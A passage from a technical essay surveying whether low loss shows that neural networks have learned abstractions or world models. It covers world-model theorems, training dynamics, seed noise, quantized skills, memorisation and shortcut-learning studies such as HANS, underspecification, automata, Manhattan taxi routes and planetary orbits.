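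Classification and regression are decisions of this kind, with the payoff equal to minus the loss, so the theorem applies to ordinary predictors. But it requires a low loss under a very large range of changed conditions, and held-out loss normally measures performance under only one set of conditions. For example, a network might use a hospital's records to predict a disease from its symptoms very accurately. The records could be the same whether the disease causes the symptoms or the symptoms cause the disease, so the loss on them can't show which is true. The difference would show in a ward where a treatment had suppressed the symptoms.

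Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent with many goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. An observer can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

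√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.068. The bound drops to 0.007 when n is 10,001. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that transition.

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on one of two outcomes. Say the observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent can start by turning left, in which case it must press the button 100 times and see the door open at most k times. Or it can start by turning right, in which case the door must open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If the door opens 30% of the time, the agent will choose "more than k" for low k and switch to "at most k" at about k = 30, so the observer can estimate the probability from where the agent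 switches. Although the theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, the proof needs only about n goals of this kind.

Richens and colleagues prove that no such estimate is possible for an agent whose goals all concern the next state. The agent's choice of an action shows at most that it had no better one, which could be true whatever the action's probability of success. The skipper with the anchor is similar, since one short task rarely requires knowledge of anything else.

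The experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and longer training let the agents handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of uniformly good performance. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on that assumption, at least in a small environment.

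The theorem shows that an agent "contains a world model" only in the sense that one can work out the transition probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem too. Under the earlier distinction between behaving, encoding and using, this is a result about behaviour. A conclusion about the agent's internals requires the further assumption that the agent is too small to hold the table.

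### Extensions from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent with δ = ½ could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between two sequences.

The theorem still holds when the agent can't see the state of its environment, even if all states look identical to it. Cifuentes explains that this surprising result depends on how the goals are worded. They refer to the hidden states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to choose the better bet, although it may never find out whether it has won. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything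 about the hidden states. A language model's loss also refers only to what can be observed, since it scores predictions of text. The model therefore needs to represent hidden facts only to the extent that they affect the text.

Two other papers are about what an agent must keep in memory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that average regret is low over a set of bets about the future. Suppose that an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another. An agent with the same memory after both histories must bet the same way, or choose its bet with the same probabilities, and will win half its bets on average. An agent that distinguished them would win 90%. So an agent with low regret cannot have the same memory after both. The reasoning is the same as for cross-entropy, with lost bets in place of nats. Nayebi stresses that it applies only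 to distinctions that the bets test.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for agents that aren't told which environment they are in. For example, two mazes might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the junction with different memories in each maze. The closer it is to optimal, the less the two sets of memories can overlap. If the same turn worked in both mazes, the agent would not need to tell them apart. Even when it does need to, it need not know anything else about how they differ. Yamin and colleagues recover the mazes' full dynamics only with further assumptions about what the memory can predict.

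The proof that short-sighted agents need no world model relies on seeing only which action they choose, so it may not apply to next-token prediction, even though that task also looks short-sighted. Nayebi likewise shows that simple yes-or-no bets can leave an agent's probabilities undetermined even if it bets perfectly. The probabilities become recoverable if the agent must also choose between each bet and lotteries with various known odds. Cross-entropy is closer to the lotteries, because it penalises any wrong probability and not just a wrong choice. A low loss therefore constrains the model's probabilities for the next token, on the kinds of text that the loss covers.

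### Does training find the lower loss?

All these theorems start from a predictor or agent that already performs well. They don't show that gradient descent will produce one, which is the second premise.

Gradient descent follows the slope at its current position, so it has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. Suppose the loss is (1 − ab)², where a and b are two parameters. The loss is zero when both equal 1. If both start at 0.01, the slope for each is only about 0.02, because changing one barely affects the loss while the other is near zero. If both start at exactly zero, the slope is zero and the parameters never change. By contrast, a loss of (1 − a)² has a slope of about 2 at either starting point.

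A forum post, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, argues that gradient descent should mostly find structures that it can build in steps, each of which lowers the loss on its own. It compares two craters that look identical near the bottom, but one has a valley leading into it and so collects water from a much larger area. The post cites a result on functions of yes-or-no inputs in a simplified setting, where the difficulty of learning depends on the largest number of inputs that must be combined in one step. With inputs written as +1 or −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ adds one input at a time and is relatively easy to learn. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone, the parity of three bits, has no such intermediate steps.

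Repeated training runs usually end with similar losses, and the post explains how this could happen even if none of them finds nearly the best solution. Suppose a network could learn 10,000 small structures, each of which would reduce the loss by the same amount and has an independent 70% chance of forming. Nearly every run would learn about 7,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 46, so the losses would be almost equal. Yet two runs would differ on about 4,200 of the structures. If real training is anything like this, a network can fail to learn an abstraction that would reduce its loss, and similar losses don't show that two networks have learned the same things.

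Simon-Pepin Lehalleur accepted much of this in a reply from the perspective of developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training. Lehalleur took the post to mean that the route training takes has a large effect on a network's parameters but very little on the function it computes. On that reading, different runs would mostly gain the same abilities by different means. The example also makes the strong assumption that the chances are independent. If some structures are much easier to reach than others, most runs will acquire the same ones.

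Another objection is gradient starvation. Once a network has found one way to get the right answers, it receives little further training signal to learn another. For a yes-or-no question, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's score for the correct answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to that answer. Training adjusts each feature's influence on the score in proportion to this number. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the number falls from 0.5 to 0.01, even for a feature that would be a better guide than the one the network is using.

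Suppose a shortcut is right 99% of the time, and the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the shortcut's answer. Its average loss is 0.056 nats, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The average pressure to learn a feature that is *always* right falls from 0.5 under guessing to 0.02. Half of the remaining pressure comes from the 1% of cases where the shortcut fails.

This slows learning, but as long as the shortcut makes mistakes, the network can still reduce its loss by learning the better feature. If the shortcut never failed on the training distribution, lacking the better feature wouldn't raise the loss. The first premise would then fail, because the task as trained wouldn't require the abstraction. When lacking the feature does raise the loss, gradient starvation makes it uncertain whether the network will learn the abstraction before training stops.

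A broader objection came up in a forum debate about whether future AI systems would reason about their own training. Some participants had argued that a system that did so would get a lower loss, and that training would therefore favour it. A critic replied that one can't infer that gradient descent will find an algorithm from describing it in words and judging that it would have a lower loss. The critic pointed out that developers often stop training early. In distillation, moreover, a small network that learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one can reach a substantially lower loss than the same network trained directly on the data until it stops improving, so ordinary training had missed better parameter values.

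The main reply was that training obviously favours algorithms with low loss, whether or not those algorithms reason about training. Given the loss that future networks are likely to reach, one can ask which of the algorithms with that loss gradient descent would find most easily. The critic said that nobody knows enough about which algorithms gradient descent tends to find to answer that question.

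Distillation seems to me the strongest evidence here, and it counts against the second premise as a general law.

The argument does not have to assume that training found the lowest loss available if the measured held-out loss is already below the lowest a network can reach without the abstraction. If the loss is still above that threshold, we have only weak reason to expect the network to learn the abstraction with further training just because it would lower the loss.

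## Rare abstractions barely move the average loss

A language model's loss is an average over every token in the text, and any one abstraction affects only some of them. The amount by which it lowers the average is the product of two numbers:

fall in average loss = share of tokens where it matters × average saving on those tokens

Suppose a rule matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability a model gives the correct token from 0.10 to 0.74. The model now usually gets these tokens right instead of wrong, and its loss on each falls by 2 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats. A model without the rule could get the same reduction by multiplying the probability it gives to every correct token by 1.0002, which would turn 0.5 into 0.5001.

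Lacking an abstraction can therefore raise the loss, as the argument's first premise says, but by too little for anyone to notice. A rarely needed rule can still appear often enough in training for a network to learn it. OPEN-1B trained on roughly 400 billion tokens, so a rule needed once in 10,000 tokens would come up about 40 million times. Even with that many examples, the average loss may not show whether the network has learned the rule.

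### Smaller than the noise between runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting parameters and, usually, the random order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of held-out loss due to the seed was 0.00267 for a model with 50 million parameters, which is about 13 times the effect of the rule. The average losses of such models with and without the rule would differ by two standard errors only if each group had more than 1,400 training runs.

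Other recent figures are of the same order or larger. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006 for models with 125 million parameters, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives 0.008 for models with 300 million parameters and little data. These models are all small because few groups can afford to repeat a large run just to measure the noise. According to *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), researchers who compare training methods routinely treat a difference of around 0.01 as meaningful, which is what fifty rules like the one above would add up to.

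The effect is easy to see on the tokens where the rule matters. The loss there changes by 2 nats, far more than changing the random seed would be likely to change it. The parity of 100-bit strings was similar, in that the extra loss was large on the parity bit but tiny when averaged over the whole string.

Runs with different seeds also seem to disagree most on the tokens that affect the average loss least. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones, and on function words such as "the" than on words with more content. A stable average is therefore weak evidence of stability on rare tokens, though this result doesn't show that any of the models lacked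 an abstraction.

### How far counting words goes

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same two or three words in a collection of text. It involves no neural network and can run on a personal computer, yet it achieves most of the reduction in loss that a model with tens of billions of parameters achieves over an untrained network.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen's essay about GPT-3, gives losses for predicting text one character at a time. A predictor that assigns all 256 possible bytes the same probability has a loss of 8 bits per character. Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 in 1996 with n-grams of varying length, and Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7. The comparison is rough because the texts differed, but on these numbers the n-grams achieve about 90% of the improvement from uniform guessing to human prediction.

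The 90% figure overstates how much of a person's understanding of English the n-grams have. They have trouble even closing the brackets and quotation marks that a text has opened. The percentage is high mainly because the starting loss is so high. The frequencies of letters and spaces alone bring the loss from 8 bits to around 5, which is already 41% of the way. A researcher who can explain most of a network's loss has therefore explained very little of how the network differs from a table of counts.

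### Are the last gains the informative ones?

Branwen draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same pattern. Common and simple regularities reduce the loss most, so a model learns them first. After that, it can only lower the loss further by learning something harder. Branwen illustrates this with a rough account of training.

| What the model has picked up | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
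| Nothing | 8 |
| Frequencies of letters and spaces | about 5 |
| Words, punctuation and plurals | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Sentences that make sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |

The general order is still widely accepted. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) similarly describes models learning basic correlations first and rarer, more complex ones later. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn the statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones.

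One of Branwen's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has not learned how names relate to pronouns gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would immediately notice a wrong pronoun. Failing to track whether a character is dead adds far less to the average loss, because the occasions for that mistake are much rarer.

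When Branwen wrote, good models were worse than people at predicting text by more than 0.4 bits per character. Branwen argues that this gap had to consist of everything the models still lacked, including knowing that ice cream freezes in a freezer and keeping track of what a dozen scheming dinner guests want from one another. On this view, the last reductions in loss require the deepest understanding, and a model that closed the gap would have to understand what it was reading.

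I think the argument is right for a predictor whose loss is close to a *known* floor. A network within 0.01 nats of the floor must have learned every abstraction whose absence would raise the loss by more than 0.01 nats, although it could still be missing dozens of rules that would each lower the loss by only 0.0002 nats.

But nobody knows the floor for English. The essay quotes Shannon's 1951 estimate, based on people guessing upcoming characters, that English has an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. That range is about 50 times as wide as the loss added by the pronoun mistake, even within the sentence about Janelle. Human performance isn't a floor either, because a network that has read far more than any person can beat people at predicting names, dates and famous quotations. It could therefore reach 0.7 bits per character while still being worse than people at keeping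 track of the dinner guests.

The argument also requires that the model has run out of easier ways to lower the loss, but text contains an enormous number of these, such as learning another surname or song lyric. A passage that appears on hundreds of websites will probably be in both the training data and the held-out data, so memorising it lowers the held-out loss too. Branwen also raises this worry, and imagines a model that keeps absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning anything deeper. A fall in the average loss doesn't show whether the model has learned an abstraction or just more of these facts and patterns.

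The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* grants that deep abilities lower the loss, but objects that together they might account for only the last small reduction before the loss reaches the entropy of text. That reduction might be too small to distinguish from noise without a far larger held-out set. The last bits of loss would then indeed require the deepest abilities, but a model could stop just short of them without anyone being able to tell from its loss.

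GPT-3 convinced Branwen that this kind of training works in practice, but the evidence came from what people found when they tried the model, especially its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Branwen wrote in the essay that nobody knew what a further fall in loss would add.

### A smooth curve from many sudden steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a similar idea into a mathematical model. They wanted to explain how average loss can fall smoothly as networks grow while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. The loss follows a power law, which means that each doubling in size cuts its excess over some limiting value by the same percentage.

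Michaud and colleagues suppose that a prediction task breaks down into separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a skill or doesn't. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so that a randomly chosen prediction relies on the k-th skill with probability

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the skills become rarer, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version each prediction relies on exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network with the first n skills then pays an extra b − a whenever it needs one of the others:

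L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onwards, which is n^−α/α. The excess loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills. The following numbers assume α = 1 and a saving of 2 nats for each skill.

| Skills learned | Excess loss (nats) | Further fall from learning the next skill |
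|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.0121 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00122 | 0.0000012 |

The network learns each skill abruptly, and each one lowers the loss by the same 2 nats where it applies. But after the first few skills, the drops in the average loss are too small to see, and its graph looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills a network learns, n, is proportional to its number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. They also assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn from D examples is the one that appears just that many times, so n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss to D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, ten times the parameters would cut the excess loss by a factor of 10, and ten times the data by a factor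 of about 3.2.

They tested the idea on an artificial task built to have the required structure. It has 500 small problems, each asking for the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, and a label in the input shows which problem to solve. The problems' frequencies follow a power law, so some come up much more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, generally sooner for more frequent problems, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. This shows that sudden learning *can* produce a smooth curve.

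The evidence from language models was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at a certain model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They attributed this to most tokens depending on several skills at once. They acknowledged that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

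To look for the skills themselves, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Tokens that rely on the same part of the network should have gradients that affect the same parameters. Many of the groups made sense, and one contained cases of continuing a numbered sequence. The Pythia models' average loss had fallen with α ≈ 0.083, which implies that group sizes should fall off with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but also with many others.

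If α really is that small, a network must learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss.

### What later work kept and corrected

The 2023 model assumed that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The most direct correction came from *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), written by some of the same people. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two parity problems, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare one took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made little progress on it until it had nearly finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

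They trace it to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent takes small steps when the gradient is small. Adam, the optimizer they used, rescales the steps so that their size depends much less on the size of the gradient. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill's large gradient determines which way almost every parameter moves. Once the network has learned it, the rare skill's gradient is the largest one left, and Adam takes steps of nearly full size to follow it. The network can therefore learn a rare skill much sooner than the skill's tiny share of the loss would suggest. The speed at which the loss falls depends on the optimizer as well as the data.

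Another weakness, which Michaud and colleagues pointed out themselves, is that their model treats skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* repeats the criticism and adds that the groups found afterwards often don't correspond to any skill a person would recognise. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), later studies have found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A common skill might therefore be learned late if one of its prerequisites is rare.

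The idea that many abrupt gains add up to a power law has held up better. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified networks, describes an exactly solvable version by Nam and colleagues. In this version, a network learns a skill only if the training set contains an example of it and the network has room for it. The gains are abrupt because of the dynamics of training in layers. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to networks that train on the same text repeatedly. Parameters and unique data then jointly limit the number of skills, and further passes over the text add no new rare skills.

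### What the curve says about one skill

Even if the quantization model were exactly right, the loss curve would show only how many skills a network had learned. In the example with α = 1, a network that had learned the 101st skill instead of the 100th would have a loss 0.0000024 nats higher. To conclude that it had the 100th skill, one would need to know that skill's frequency rank and assume that the network learned skills in order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities in roughly this way, by estimating how often each would help with prediction. The domino effect changes when skills are learned but not their order, whereas dependencies between skills can change the order.

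A more optimistic framework by Arora and Goyal (2023), as summarised in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, implies that as the loss falls, a model improves at individual skills and at combinations of them simultaneously. In that framework, predicting a piece of text requires several skills together, so it is harder for a model to improve while leaving some of them out. When a skill is used on its own, as in the parity problems, a network can lower its average loss for a long time without improving at that skill.

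The obvious remedy is to measure the loss on specific examples or tokens instead of averaging over everything. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work from 2026 that split the loss of language models by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts a model's performance on particular tasks more accurately from the losses on individual tokens than from their average. A model's loss on the pronouns is therefore a better first test of whether it has learned which pronoun goes with "Janelle" than its average loss.

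## Low loss reached by memorising or by shortcuts

Even when an abstraction matters on almost every example, a network can reach the same loss without it if there is an easier way to get the same answers. The argument's first premise is false in such cases.

### Labels with nothing to learn

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well a network can fit its training data by memorising alone. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled "truck". The labels could then no longer be predicted from the pictures. They trained several ordinary image classifiers on these labels without changing the training settings.

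One of the networks, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, as it had in an earlier run on true labels. On new photographs, it was right 85.75% of the time after training on true labels and 9.78% of the time after training on random ones, about the same as guessing among ten categories. A larger network learned 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

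Networks of this size have more than enough parameters to memorise their training labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 parameters would be enough, a sixteenth of what the network had.

Memorising and learning can also happen together. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore reach zero training loss with any amount of learning, including none.

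Held-out loss reveals this kind of memorising. Suppose the network trained on random labels gives a probability of 0.99 to its chosen category and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. It is right one time in ten, so its held-out loss is 6.1 nats, compared with 2.3 for a network that gives all ten categories the same probability.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a puzzle raised by the experiment. A network that can fit any labels could simply memorise the true ones, yet it generalises well from them. Researchers often penalise large parameters or randomly crop the training images to improve generalisation, but these measures don't explain the result, since test accuracy was 85.75% without either and only 89.05% with both. Something in the network's design or in gradient descent must favour general rules, because memorising could lower the training loss just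 as far. In grokking, a network begins to generalise long after its training loss has fallen almost to zero.

### Passing a language test without grammar

Held-out data expose memorised answers but not shortcuts, which work on any data from the same source.

One well-studied case is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must predict whether the first sentence implies the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right without using grammar, by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

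McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set where this overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 where it doesn't. In about half of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so another crude rule can get those right.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how much ignoring grammar raises the loss. Suppose a model detects only that all the words overlap, and gives "implies" a probability of 0.89 on such pairs, which matches its true frequency. Its average loss on them is 0.34 nats, counting only the choice between "implies" and "doesn't imply". Using grammar perfectly could lower the loss by at most that much on 2,419 of about 393,000 training pairs, or 0.002 nats on average over the whole set. Grammar may lower the loss on other pairs too, but ignoring it on the pairs where the overlap rule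 applies barely raises the training loss.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set called HANS to find out which rule models had learned. It has 30,000 pairs, and in half of them the overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the wrong answer. They tested four models, including BERT, a 2018 transformer that is first trained to fill in missing words and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on a particular task. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, the models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would score 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that swaps the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

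BERT seems to have had the grammatical information it needed. An earlier study had found that the same version was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires distinguishing the subject from the object. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it apparently encoded this distinction but didn't use it for the task. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data made the failures less severe, as one would expect if the original data had rarely required the models to use grammar.

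In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. On held-out MNLI pairs, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

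*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better copies as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. This may overstate the better copies' use of syntax, because a score of 66% is not far above guessing and no copy got more than 4% of the passive sentences right. McCoy and colleagues report accuracy, not loss. Held-out loss might have distinguished the copies a little better, but by the estimate above the difference would probably be a few thousandths of a nat at most.

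Current language models handle much harder sentences than these, so BERT's scores are mainly of historical interest. But the estimate of 0.002 nats is a property of MNLI, so using grammar on these pairs would lower the loss just as little for a modern network trained only on MNLI.

### When several rules fit equally well

Learning grammar would have lowered the loss on MNLI slightly, but in other cases learning the better rule doesn't lower the loss at all. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors with about the same held-out performance.

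Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A disease with β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 grows at 0.3 per day, and so does a disease with β = 0.4 and D = 10. But by the standard equations, 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 40% at the peak of the second.

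A model fitted to the first few weeks has the same loss with either pair of values. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D in gradient descent.

They looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 copies of a standard network with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Copies of a much larger network that had first trained on 300 million images showed the same pattern, varying by 0.09 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.9 points on photographs with corrupted contrast.

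All 50 copies shared the fall from 76% to 20%, and the spread between seeds is small by comparison, so most of the failure on pixelated images did not depend on the seed. A network can recognise objects in clear photographs without learning to recognise them from a few coarse blocks of colour.

Sometimes a shortcut lowers the loss more than the intended abstraction can. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the predictor with the lowest held-out loss has to use the ink. A network that used only the lesion's appearance would have a higher loss, but it would be more useful to a doctor who hadn't yet made a diagnosis. A loss lower than appearance alone allows is then evidence that the network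 is using the ink.

### Counting instead of stepping through states

When a task follows exact rules, it is easier to work out what a network has learned instead of the intended abstraction. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to imitate finite-state automata. An automaton is in one of a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads moves it to its next state. One of the simplest automata tracks parity and has two states, odd and even.

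A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel, and each layer can do only a limited number of sequential steps, so a transformer with a few layers can't step through 100 symbols one at a time. Liu and colleagues prove that it can get the same result by combining the effects of symbols. It first works out the joint effect of the first and second symbols, the third and fourth, and so on, all at once. It then combines these pairs into groups of four and keeps doubling the group size, so seven rounds cover 100 symbols. Parity needs only one layer, which can count the 1s and then work out whether the count is odd.

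Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are symbols in the input. Such a solution can be correct on every possible input, so it need not be a shortcut in the usual sense.

For each of the 19 automata in the study, the best of 20 gradient descent runs produced a network that got more than 99% of the states right on new random sequences of 100 symbols. The networks could not have done this by memorising, since they trained on at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences.

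But the parity networks' accuracy dropped when 1s became more or less common than in training, and dropped sharply on longer strings. They did poorly on strings whose number of 1s was rare in the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks count the 1s correctly but have learned whether a count is odd or even only for counts that appeared in training.

The training data required little more than that. A random 100-bit string usually has about 50 ones, and only about one string in 60,000 has more than 70. A million training strings would include about 16 of these, and a network could get every such string wrong without visibly affecting its held-out loss.

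Liu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps only a memory state. It remained perfectly accurate on strings that were longer or had a different share of 1s than those in training. So did a transformer that they trained to write down each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent symbols. The earlier argument about memory states implies that the LSTM had to keep a running parity to solve the task, while an ordinary transformer did not.

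### Directions without a map

A city's streets also form an automaton, with intersections as states and turns as moves between them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used records of Manhattan taxi rides to build lists of directions, each with an origin and a destination followed by moves such as "east" or "north". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They made three training sets, one of shortest routes, one of shortest routes after small random changes to each street's length, and one of random walks. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next direction, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

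The models passed the usual checks for having learned the map. The turn with the highest probability was almost always legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

A legal next move can be weak evidence that a model has learned a game's rules. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. They prove that a model has recovered all the rules if it is *exactly* right about which next moves are legal in every state, but being nearly right guarantees much less.

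In an automaton, two sequences of moves that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues based their stricter test on this. They took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same onward directions after both. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

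| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Same continuations from same place | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Isolated mistakes in an otherwise accurate map therefore don't fully explain the model's errors.

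The training sets differed in how much of the map a model had to learn to reach a low loss. Shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, so a model trained on them can be very bad at recovering without any increase in its loss. Random walks include all kinds of wrong turns, and the model trained on them still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random turns replaced its own at three out of four steps.

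That model's 50% on the strictest test may make it look worse than it is. The test treats a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, so two probabilities just above and just below 1% count as a disagreement. Giving 1% to a street that doesn't exist adds only 0.01 nats to the loss at that intersection, so a model can predict turns well even if its map has many such streets and looks absurd.

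### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then tested whether the network could easily learn to predict the force on each planet, as it should if it already had something like Newton's law of gravity. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to match its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different strange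 combination of sines and cosines for each of five samples of solar systems. It did recover Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

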